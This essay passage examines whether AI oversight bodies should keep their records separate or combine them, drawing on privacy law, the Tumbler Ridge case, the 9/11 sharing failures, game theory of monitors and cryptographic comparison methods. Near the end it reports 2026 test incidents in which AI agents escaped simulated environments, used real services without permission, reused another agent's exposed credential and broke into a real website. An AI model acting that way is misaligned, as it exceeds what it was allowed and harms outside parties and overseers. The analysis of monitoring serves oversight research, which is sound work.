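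The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 directly regulates the comparison of files. Before agencies compare databases to check who is entitled to benefits, they must sign a written agreement stating the purpose, the legal authority, the expected results and when they will destroy the data. A board inside each agency has to approve it. To guard against false matches, officials must independently verify a match and give the person a chance to contest it before they cut off a payment. The act exempts several kinds of matching, including some by law enforcement agencies investigating named people.

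People who distrust rules on how data may be used point out that governments can repeal them. The United States had promised to keep census answers confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found in the archives that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in Washington.

A more recent test began in March 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers between their databases. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) requires them to give designated officials full and prompt access to all unclassified records so that waste, fraud and abuse can be found. Agency heads had 30 days to withdraw or change any guidance that blocked this access. They must also obtain "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if a third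 party keeps the database.

The government argues that separate systems duplicate work and make fraud and overpayments harder to detect. These concerns deserve to be taken seriously, because a person who claims the same benefit in two states may look honest in each and can be caught only by comparing the two lists.

The order applies only as far as existing law allows and creates no enforceable rights, so opponents have mostly sued over particular transfers of data. In *California v. HHS*, a group of states challenged the federal health department's transfer to immigration authorities of records of people on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the use of those states' records for immigration enforcement, because the departments had abandoned a long-standing policy without properly explaining why. After they supplied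 an explanation, he allowed them in December to share basic details such as addresses and immigration status, but kept the bar on the rest, including health information.

Unions brought another case, over Social Security records, a month before the order. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut spending, could use the records while the case continued. In January 2026 the government told the trial court that some of these staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. The Medicaid and Social Security rulings were both interim, and neither decided how far the government may go in combining its files.

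These cases support the civil libertarians' distrust of rules on use. They also count against the idea that separate files are much safer, since these records were separate and a presidential order was enough to start joining them. Agencies can join files quickly when both identify people by the same number, as many American files do with the Social Security number. The German court foresaw this danger in 1983, noting that its ruling on the census would be different if officials could link the answers to other records through a uniform personal identifier.

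Separation therefore protects people mainly by making misuse slower and easier to notice. Somebody has to ask for the other file, and a court can examine that request, as happened with the Medicaid records. Only deleting the data or never collecting it offers much protection against a government willing to change the rules.

### Whose interests are in an AI system's logs?

The German right rests on human dignity and the free development of a person, and courts have not extended it to software. A monitor that reads every step of an agent's reasoning does not violate the agent's privacy under current law. But the agent's logs also contain information about many people and companies.

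| What the logs contain | Whose interests are at stake | What combining them could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The user, and anyone the user talks about | Health, opinions and relationships linked to a name |
| Files that an agent opened | The customer, and the people recorded in the files | What the customer knows about them, and where it went |
| Source code, training data and hidden instructions | The developer | Trade secrets |
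| Staff messages and commands | Employees | Who raised a concern, and with whom |
| The agent's own plans and actions | Mostly the public, which has an interest in disclosure | Violations |

A monitor of AI systems wants the evidence in the last row of the table, but it can rarely get that evidence without also seeing users' data. For example, an agent that plans how to answer a message about a user's divorce repeats parts of the message in its reasoning. Both the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions and Anthropic's terms for METR make an exception for customer data, which protects users but also keeps the evaluator from seeing much of what the model does for them.

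Companies' secrets deserve less deference than personal ones. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that a corporation has no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. The law protects trade secrets because they are worth money, and a confidentiality agreement with the monitor can usually preserve that value. A company that loses a trade secret is also much easier to compensate than a person whose employer has read about their illness.

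The German test for passing data on would be a sensible guide for the evaluator, the cloud provider and the privacy authority in the opening example. Suppose the evaluator reads transcripts to find out whether agents deceive their users, and finds a user admitting to tax evasion. The evaluator may tell the privacy authority that an agent copied personal data without permission, because the authority could have demanded that record directly. It should not send the confession to the tax office unless that office could also have obtained the conversation on its own. Without this limit, every safety check would also be a search for evidence against users.

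The US Privacy Act applies to records that a federal agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. If a government testing body files transcripts by test number, the act may not cover them, even though a text search would find any name in them within seconds.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse-detection systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that the company banned it. Mother Jones later reported that she had discussed attacking a famous shopping mall.

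OpenAI told the police nothing at the time. Its staff had debated whether to alert them, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers by Owen and Hayes (2026). Survivors allege that a safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI denies that Chris Lehane, the executive blamed in the lawsuits, had any part in the decision. The company has said that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral, and Sam Altman has apologised for not telling the police.

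Privacy law did not force this choice on OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that the company cited the user's privacy, but that its own privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

After the ban, the user opened a second account and kept discussing guns and mass shootings until the month of the attack. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this account, and shared it with the authorities, only after the attacker was identified. The company had a name, an email address and internet addresses for both accounts, according to the province's complaint, but having all the records in one place did not mean that anyone had compared them.

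After the attack, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) said that officers had gone to the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there that were later returned to their owner. A report from OpenAI in June 2025 would have allowed the police to consider this history together with OpenAI's evidence. It is impossible to know whether that would have prevented the attack, and Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, warns against assuming that it would.

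### What reporting more people would cost

Sixteen days after the attack, OpenAI promised Canada's minister for AI a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the company's revised criteria take better account of users who do not mention the target, means or timing of planned violence. OpenAI wrote to the minister that, under these criteria, it would refer the account banned in June 2025 to police.

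A lower threshold also leads to more wrongful reports. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users in a country, ten of whom will carry out an attack. With a high threshold, the company reports four of the ten and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the others, or about 100 people. With a lower threshold, it reports nine of the ten and one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 10,000 people. The lower threshold adds five attackers and about 9,900 people who were writing a crime novel, venting or asking for help. The share of reports that concern an attacker falls from one in 26 to about one in 1,100.

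Combining the reports with police records would help. If the police already had something on file about two thirds of the attackers and 1% of the other people reported, they could narrow the looser threshold's 10,009 reports to 106 people, including six attackers. That is more attackers than the strict threshold finds, for nearly the same amount of investigation. But the police would first have to receive the names of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. (A later section covers ways of comparing lists without revealing them.)

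Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, in June 2026, and it was still before parliament in late September. Its duties for chatbot companies include reducing harmful content and having crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill would also create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to audit and penalise companies, as the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* explains.

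Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that a company can't find the dangerous conversations without scanning a vast number of lawful ones, and that this scanning will deter people from asking about terrorism, crime or mental illness. But OpenAI was already scanning for misuse in 2025 without any such law. A duty to report would add the transfer of conversations to someone with power over the user.

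I think Bruno's objection to the present arrangement is the stronger one. He argues that a blanket duty to report would overwhelm the police, but that nobody outside the company can examine a private threshold. An auditor could examine the threshold without reading everyone's conversations, by sampling cases just above and just below it.

A separate Canadian bill would make service providers keep more data about their customers' communications and make that data easier for police and intelligence agents to obtain. The government says it needs this to fight crimes such as extortion. In The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026), Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia objects to a "filing cabinet" of data on millions of people not suspected of a crime. The bill goes well beyond a report about one alarming account, because companies would collect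 the records before anyone had a reason to look at them.

### Does separation protect the wrong people?

Some critics think separation mainly helps people with something to hide. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in 1978 that much of what people call privacy is the concealment of facts that others could use to judge them. A fraudster gains when two benefit offices don't compare lists. Before September 2001, barriers between American intelligence officers and criminal investigators hindered the search for terrorists.

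Keeping evidence apart also benefits institutions. By the 1970s, long before *Maynard*, American intelligence agencies were using the mosaic argument in court to withhold harmless-looking documents that an enemy might piece together. OpenAI has used confidentiality in a similar way since the Tumbler Ridge attack. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company refused to give the attacker's chat history to the government of British Columbia. The province sued in September. By then the attacker was dead, and OpenAI had the most to lose from disclosure.

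Separation can also leave the developer as the only party that sees everything. A company that holds millions of people's conversations already has the kind of combined file that civil libertarians fear. Keeping outside monitors away from that file limits their power over users, but not the company's.

The best reply is that files can be kept apart and still be disclosed to a court. In the victims' lawsuits in California, OpenAI asked the judge to seal the ChatGPT logs. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the judge refused and set 8 December for their release, with weapon-making instructions and some names removed. The order covers only one user's records. The RCMP also said that every company had complied with its requests.

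In 2007 the law professor Daniel Solove answered the claim that only people with something to hide need privacy. He argued that a combined file can harm honest people because officials use it to make decisions that they can neither see nor correct. The German court made the same point about the counter-terrorism database, where a person could face intrusive measures because of an entry they did not know about.

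These replies work well when somebody already has a reason to open a particular file, but they don't help find violations that raise no suspicion, like the false deletion reports described earlier. To find those, someone has to compare records on cases that are nearly all innocent, and separation exists largely to prevent such comparisons.

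## How do separate monitors fail to act on what they know?

Monitors often fail to act on what they know even when the law lets them share it. Evidence may never reach the person who could use it. Several monitors may know of a violation but each expect another to report it. A violation may fall in a gap between two monitors' mandates, so that neither is responsible for finding it. When monitors disagree, the party they oversee can rely on the verdict it prefers.

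### The search for Khalid al-Mihdhar

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. American intelligence had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000, and the CIA knew that he had an American visa. In March 2000 the CIA learned from a cable that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. According to the 9/11 Commission, several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The CIA also did not put Mihdhar on the State Department's watchlist.

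By January 2001 the FBI was investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen. An informant shared by the FBI and the CIA recognised Khallad, who had helped to direct the bombing, in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur. The identification linked Mihdhar to a man behind the attack, but the CIA did not tell the FBI. The Commission found goodwill on both sides. The informant spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer who questioned him usually did not translate for his FBI colleague and friend. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the FBI agent could not read.

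On 11 June 2001, analysts from both agencies met the New York FBI agents working on the Cole case. They showed the agents photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and the agents asked why anyone had taken them. The Commission calls the two main analysts "Jane" and "Dave".

| At the meeting | What they knew | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| "Dave", CIA analyst | Mihdhar had a visa and planned to visit New York; Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles; a source had placed Mihdhar with Khallad | He thought he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information, and nobody asked what he knew |
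| "Jane", FBI analyst | Intelligence reports linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | The reports required permission before she could share them with criminal investigators |
| New York agents | The same facility had come up in their earlier work on the bombings of two embassies | They did not know that Mihdhar had any link to it |

"Jane" later said she had assumed that "Dave" would volunteer any answers he had. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

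A colleague had asked an FBI analyst called "Mary" to review the old material in her free time. On 21 August "Mary" found the cable about Hazmi. The next day she and "Jane" learned that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and by 24 August both men were on the watchlist. On 28 August "Jane" sent the New York office a request to find Mihdhar. She marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and on 11 September he wrote to the Los Angeles office for help.

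The Commission believes that a bigger and different search might have found the two men, who were using their real names. The FBI could then have detained them for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case. But the Commission accepts that investigators would also have needed luck. The Commission knew in hindsight which cable mattered, whereas officials in the summer of 2001 faced an unprecedented number of threat reports, most of them about targets overseas.

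### What the wall required and what people believed

One of the Cole investigators read the request about Mihdhar and wanted to join the search. "Jane" wrongly told him that "the wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations prevented this. She also told him that he had to destroy his copy of the request.

The wall grew out of a 1978 law on surveillance of foreign agents. Courts took the law to mean that gathering foreign intelligence had to be the main purpose of such surveillance, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for passing the results to prosecutors. The 9/11 Commission found that officials misunderstood the procedures almost immediately.

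| Question | What the rules required | What many officials believed |
|---|---|---|
| May FBI intelligence agents inform prosecutors? | Yes; the 1995 procedures required sharing and regulated how it happened | Only through one Justice Department office |
| May they inform the FBI's criminal agents? | The 1995 procedures did not deal with this | Not about this surveillance, and later not about any intelligence |
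| May criminal agents see the NSA's Bin Ladin reports? | Yes, with prior approval, which the NSA had given for the Mihdhar search | No |
| Could a criminal agent look for Mihdhar? | Yes, under the existing Cole case | No, only an intelligence agent could |

The Justice Department office in the table had made itself the gatekeeper, though the procedures did not provide for this. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's surveillance requests to court unless it controlled the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could end their careers. Three reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that the sharing was not happening. The 1995 policies did not even apply to information from the CIA and NSA, according to a monograph by the Commission's staff, as described by the Federation of American Scientists.

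Officials saw that sharing too much could hurt their careers but sharing too little would not, so they read every rule as stricter than it was. Abolishing the 1995 procedures would therefore not have made "Dave" speak up. OpenAI's staff may be growing similarly cautious about sharing information if they believe that the company fired three researchers for talking to METR.

### Leaving it to someone else

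After September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe in three ways. An extra guard can cause a common-mode error, one that defeats several safeguards at once, for instance by helping attackers from inside. Guards may shirk when they expect others to be alert. And managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

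Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, suggests further harms, such as guards no longer believing they are valued members of a team. But he points out that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

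People can shirk without being lazy, as the sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that *n* monitors all know of a violation and that one report is enough to stop it. Each monitor gains *b* if anybody reports. A monitor that reports also loses *c*, for example through legal fees or a worse relationship with the developer.

Let *s* be the probability that any one monitor stays silent. Reporting brings a monitor *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent brings it *b* unless the other *n* − 1 monitors are silent too, which is worth *b*(1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹) on average. If reporting paid better, every monitor would report, and each would then prefer to leave it to the others. If silence paid better, none would report, and each would then prefer to do so. In a stable outcome where all behave alike, the two choices must therefore be worth the same:

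*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *s*ⁿ⁻¹), so *s*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*.

The chance that all *n* monitors stay silent is *s*ⁿ, which equals (*c*/*b*) raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If the burden of reporting is a fifth of its benefit, *c*/*b* is 0.2.

| Monitors who know | Chance that a given monitor stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
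| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | Nearly 20% |

A lone monitor always reports because nobody else will. Adding monitors makes each one so much less likely to report that the group becomes less reliable.

The result assumes that all the monitors are certain about the violation, have the same things to gain and lose, and decide at the same time without talking. It also assumes that each benefits equally no matter who reports, so none gets credit for reporting or blame for staying silent. Uncertainty about the danger could make the problem worse. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites climate experiments in which players stopped paying for a common safeguard when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

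Laboratory evidence supports only part of the theory. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that individuals in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, partly because people's choices are noisier than the theory assumes and one volunteer is enough. The danger of adding monitors may therefore be smaller than the table implies, although each monitor still has an incentive to wait.

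The theory also suggests remedies. The game has other stable outcomes, in which one particular monitor always reports and the others rely on it, so naming that monitor in advance removes the problem. A developer might win over the named monitor, so a second could be required to report if the first has not done so within, say, two days. Halving the cost of reporting cuts the chance that five monitors all stay silent from 13% to about 6%. If the penalty for keeping quiet about a known violation is larger than *c*, reporting is a monitor's best choice whatever the others do. A penalty works only if somebody can later establish what the monitor knew.

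### Could anyone have stopped it?

Monitors may also fail because none of them has enough power to act alone. Mohsen and Naumov describe three factories around three lakes, A, B and C. The first factory can put its waste in lake A or B, the second in B or C, and the third in A or C. The factories choose in turn, and if two choose the same lake, its fish die.

Suppose the first factory picks A and the second picks C. The third must then use a lake that already has waste in it, so fish die whatever it does. The second factory could have picked B, but the third might still have picked A and killed the fish there. No factory could at any point have guaranteed by itself that all the fish would survive. Mohsen and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. If one company controls the second and third factories, the gap disappears, because that company can always keep the waste in separate lakes.

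Requiring all three monitors to agree before suspending an agent creates the same kind of gap. If the agent then does harm, no single monitor could have prevented it. If each monitor may suspend an agent alone, all three are responsible for any harm they could have stopped, which Mohsen and Naumov call peer 3-oversight. However, this would raise the rate of needless suspensions from 0.1% to 27.1% of innocent cases, given the error rates assumed earlier.

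A group with peer (*k* + 1)-oversight is protected against *k* rogue agents working together, because at least one other agent can still prevent the harm. Because Mohsen and Naumov proved that *k* agents are enough for peer *k*-oversight, a designer need not hand out more stopping power than the guarantee requires. But peer oversight guarantees only that enough agents could have acted. It does not solve the volunteer's dilemma, and it would not have helped the New York agents, who had the power to search for Mihdhar but did not know they should.

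### Gaps between mandates

In 2001 the CIA and other U.S. foreign intelligence agencies watched for threats to American interests abroad, while domestic agencies waited for signs of terrorist cells already inside the United States. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was looking for foreigners who would enter the country to attack it, as the hijackers did. "John", a CIA official working at the FBI, re-examined the Kuala Lumpur material in May 2001, but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not check whether any of the men were in the United States. He told the Commission that the CIA defended zones while the FBI followed individuals. Mihdhar was dangerous because he moved from one zone to another.

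Mandates can also conflict even when everyone does their job properly. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigeration. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged their use because they replaced chemicals that destroy ozone. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, but a different treaty covered warming, and governments took decades to amend the protocol.

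AI products create similar gaps because several companies build each one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, trace a chain from the developer that trains a model, through the companies that adapt it, to a user such as a bank. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how the bank will use it, and the bank may not know about those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when parts made by different companies interact. A bank regulator who questions only the bank may therefore miss information held by a company outside the regulator's mandate.

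Mengesha notes that developers' safety policies sort dangers into categories, each with its own triggers for action. They include no plan for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. The people responsible would have to work out their roles during the emergency.

### Picking the kinder verdict

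If a developer can choose whose verdict counts, having several monitors makes it easier to get a clean verdict on a violation, even if every monitor is honest. In the opening example, each monitor misses 40% of violations, so a developer with one monitor has a 40% chance of a clean verdict on a given violation. If it can consult three independent monitors and publish any one clean verdict, its chance rises to 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%, and with five monitors it is 92.2%. Publishing every verdict removes this advantage, as long as the developer cannot commission assessments secretly and withhold the unfavorable ones.

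States do something similar when they take a dispute to whichever international body suits them, which is called forum shopping. According to Cihon and colleagues, rich countries resisted a UN trade body's efforts to address intellectual property. They pushed the subject to a specialist agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Leading AI companies joined the OECD's expert group on AI but seem to have given less priority to some UN meetings.

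Forum shopping can also be a way to bypass a deadlocked body. Campaigners against landmines left slow disarmament talks and won a ban through a separate treaty. The practice therefore does most harm when the party under oversight chooses the forum, which strong states and companies can usually do more easily than their critics.

### Did merging the files help?

From 2003, American states set up fusion centers, where police and other public agencies collect and analyse information together, with federal support. A Senate subcommittee investigated the centers for two years and concluded that the programme had threatened civil liberties while doing little to combat terrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

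The investigators reviewed 13 months of the centers' reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat. Of 386 unclassified reports, nearly 300 had no connection to terrorism. One draft described a leaflet that told members of a motorcycle club to be polite to the police and have a designated driver. A supervisor stopped the draft because nothing in the leaflet was objectionable. An Illinois center claimed that Russian hackers had disabled a water pump, and federal intelligence officials repeated the claim to Congress as fact. The FBI found that the pump had burned out. The subcommittee blamed the reports' poor quality partly on reporting quotas.

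The Department of Homeland Security called the findings "out of date, inaccurate and misleading" and said the investigators had refused to look at relevant intelligence, as FCW's *Panel hits DHS on fusion centers* (2012) reports. Peter King, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, said the report had ignored many of the centers' important contributions. Officials had credited them with helping to uncover a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Even the subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and praised the centers for a significant role in recent terrorism cases, so the department could cite the committee's favorable verdict against the subcommittee's critical one. Dansky (2012), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, criticised the committee's statement on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union.

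Both sides may be partly right. A study of written reports will miss a useful phone call between two officers who met at a center. But the subcommittee's examples show that merging does not by itself make staff better at judging what matters, and a quota rewards them for passing on useless information. A merged office for AI oversight could fail the same way if its funders counted alerts instead of checking whether they were true.

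### One central body or many?

Cihon and colleagues examine whether a single international institution should govern AI, using the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. The same considerations apply to monitors within one country.

A central body has more power than separate ones. The WTO's rules, for example, are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Centralisation also saves money and expertise, because separate bodies must each hire scarce specialists, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot afford to attend every body's meetings. It also leaves less room for contradictory mandates.

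However, central bodies are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, a long time in AI. A central body that can impose strict rules may also put off the powerful states whose participation matters most. If it becomes captured or ineffective, nothing else may be able to take its place, and its existence may block better efforts. A company that wants to influence the rules has only one place to lobby. (Many small bodies offer only partial protection from capture, because rich companies can send people to all of them and their critics cannot.)

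In polycentric governance, many bodies make and enforce rules without a common superior. Its supporters expect these bodies to try different approaches and learn from one another. The bodies can also start work before the whole world agrees. Their separate efforts sometimes lead to coordination from below, as when many trade agreements came together in the WTO, but that took decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict or fill each other's gaps.

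Monitors can centralise some tasks without merging entirely. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a set time, but each keeps its own health service. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that people in different countries need not argue over terms during an emergency. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record what they plan to do in particular emergencies. A public authority would run the registry and look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. The registry would address unclaimed responsibility and gaps between mandates at low cost, though companies may file vague plans to keep their freedom of action. Mengesha would have companies post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act as promised.

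### Who knew what in the summer of 2026?

Four incidents involving AI agents in 2026 show how long news took to travel from one organisation to another.

| Incident | What happened first | When the other party learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Attack on 11–13 July; Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| UK AISI's tests | Tests began on 25 July; UK AISI found the problem on 28 July | UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August |
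| Irregular's tests | Date not public | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Medicare portal | Access in June | Australia received a report in September |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim's evidence and OpenAI's were brought together a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face's decision to publish probably helped, because a company that doesn't know who attacked it doesn't know whom to ask. OpenAI at least knew of an attack it could check its own records against, whereas nobody had told the New York agents in 2001 what to look for.

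OpenAI (2026) described the other two sets of tests in a post of 4 August. UK AISI was measuring how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. It had given them live internet access so that they could fetch tools, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 19 cases, agents went beyond the simulation and used real outside services without permission. Two of these cases involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models.

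UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers after three days, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI learned of it six days later. In one of the two OpenAI cases, the agent used a credential that the other company's agent had left exposed. Each developer would have seen only its own agent's part in this. UK AISI could connect the two parts because it ran both agents, which is an advantage of having one tester for several companies.

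The starting date is also troubling, because UK AISI began the tests five days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to agents that were also taking a hacking test. The Times had reported the story by 22 July. Either the people who set up the new tests had not learned of the risk, or they judged it acceptable. UK AISI acknowledged that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and that this may have contributed.

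Irregular, a security company, meant to keep its tests off the internet and told the models that they had no access. A mistake in the test environment gave them access anyway. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and OpenAI's model broke into the real website. Irregular found related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Because several companies used the same tester, one mistake affected them all, but the tester could also warn them all once it found the mistake.

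Both cases show a gap between mandates. Developers relied on the testers to monitor the models, but it was less clear who was monitoring the tests. OpenAI has promised to review how it and its testers agree on internet access, isolation, monitoring and conditions for stopping a test, and to create clearer ways to notify others. This suggests that nobody had fully settled these duties before July. None of the four incidents offers clear evidence that a developer used one monitor's verdict against another's, although developers and testers would have an obvious motive to blame each other for a badly specified test.

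The report to Australia about the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance system, took by far the longest. Over three months, an organisation may delete the access logs it would need to find out what an intruder saw. Arrangements for such warnings are still rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed public information up to the end of August, found that fewer than 30% of 24 countries had reasonably stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Sharing warnings across borders was among the clearest gaps. California's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would not fill that gap, because those reports go to the state's emergency office.

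## Can monitors warn one another without opening their files?

Monitors can warn one another while revealing very little. The privacy authority in the opening example can tell the cloud provider that it has flagged an agent without showing whose data the agent opened. This kind of warning is useful when one monitor can recognise the violation from its own records. When the violation is visible only in the combined records, the monitors can use one of several cryptographic methods to compare their records without handing them over.

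| Arrangement | What leaves a monitor's files | Violations it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Judge separately, then compare conclusions | Nothing until every monitor has a verdict, then the verdicts | Those that at least one monitor recognises |
| Exchange flags | One bit for each case | Those that at least one monitor recognises |
| Search an index | Whether the monitor has a record of a given agent or file | Those in which two records name the same agent or file |
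| Unseal records | Everything about the cases that meet a set condition | Those that produce enough flags |
| Run a joint computation | Only the agreed result | Any that the program can detect in the combined records |

The arrangements in the table reveal progressively more, from the top row down to unsealing. A joint computation is an exception because it uses every record but may release only a yes or no.

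### Verdicts, flags and indexes

Monitors protect their independence by reaching their verdicts before comparing them, but a monitor could still quietly change its verdict after hearing the others'. To prevent this, each monitor can first send the others a short code computed from its verdict and a random number. Nobody can work out the verdict from the code. Once all the codes have arrived, the monitors reveal their verdicts and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the codes to check that no verdict has changed.

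A flag needs a case number that all the monitors use, or nobody can tell that two flags concern the same agent. The monitors should also exchange lists of the cases they have checked.

An index shows who has relevant records, as Germany's counter-terrorism database mostly did. A stricter index returns only "match" or "no match". If OpenAI and Hugging Face had shared an index of suspicious credentials and storage accounts in July 2026, they could have connected their investigations as soon as both had entered the matching strings.

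The companies could enter fingerprints instead of the strings. This works for a long random credential but not for a phone number, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all possible phone numbers and see which ones are in the index.

### When should flags open a file?

Suppose each of the three monitors stores an encrypted copy of its records on every case, and all three copies for a case open when enough monitors flag it. This rule has the following results for 10,000 cases, 100 of them violations, at the error rates assumed earlier.

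| Flags needed | Violations opened | Innocent cases opened | Innocent cases per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94 | 2,683 | 29 |
| Two | 65 | 277 | 4 |
| Three | 22 | 10 | 0.5 |

Lowering the threshold from three flags to two opens 43 more cases with violations and 267 more innocent ones, or about six innocent cases for each extra violation. Lowering it again to one flag opens about 84 more innocent cases for each extra violation. A designer who would accept opening ten innocent cases to catch one more violation should therefore set the threshold at two flags.

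Secret sharing, a cryptographic method that Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented independently in 1979, can enforce the threshold. Suppose the key to a case is the number 7. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each monitor one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Each monitor releases its point when it flags the case. Any two points determine the line, and so the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes do the arithmetic with remainders, so that a single point gives no clue to the key. Whoever draws the line knows the key, so the monitors must either trust that party to forget it or use a method that creates the points without such a party.

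Flags alone are a weak safeguard, because monitors can misuse them. Under the two-flag rule, any two monitors that want the third's records on someone can flag that person. If one monitor flags everything, a single flag from either of the others is enough to open a case, and the rule opens 1,881 innocent cases instead of 277. A judge who holds a second key could refuse such requests. To judge them sensibly, the judge would need to know why each monitor raised its flag, so the monitors would have to reveal slightly more before any files are opened.

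No threshold helps with violations that don't produce flags, such as the false deletion reports described earlier. A flag rule would have to open nearly everything to open these cases.

### Comparing two secret lists

Private set intersection finds the entries that two lists have in common and hides the rest. Suppose the cloud provider lists the files that left the company (5, 12 and 20), and the privacy authority lists the files into which an agent copied personal data (7, 12 and 15). Any file on both lists, in this case number 12, is a violation.

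The two monitors agree on a prime number, here 101, and each picks a secret power, 3 for the provider and 7 for the authority. To disguise a number, a monitor raises it to its secret power, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder.

1. The provider disguises its list, which becomes 24, 11 and 21, and sends it to the authority.
2. The authority disguises those numbers again with its own power and returns the results, 16, 29 and 82, in the same order.
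3. The authority disguises its own list, shuffles it and sends the result: 38, 90 and 99.
4. The provider disguises these numbers again and gets 29, 83 and 93.

The number 29 is in both doubly disguised lists. It was second in the list that came back, so the provider knows that its second file, number 12, is also on the authority's list. The method works because raising a number to the third power and then the seventh gives the same result as doing it in the opposite order. The provider also learns how many files the authority listed, but not that they include 7 and 15. With a prime as small as 101, the provider could find the authority's power by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

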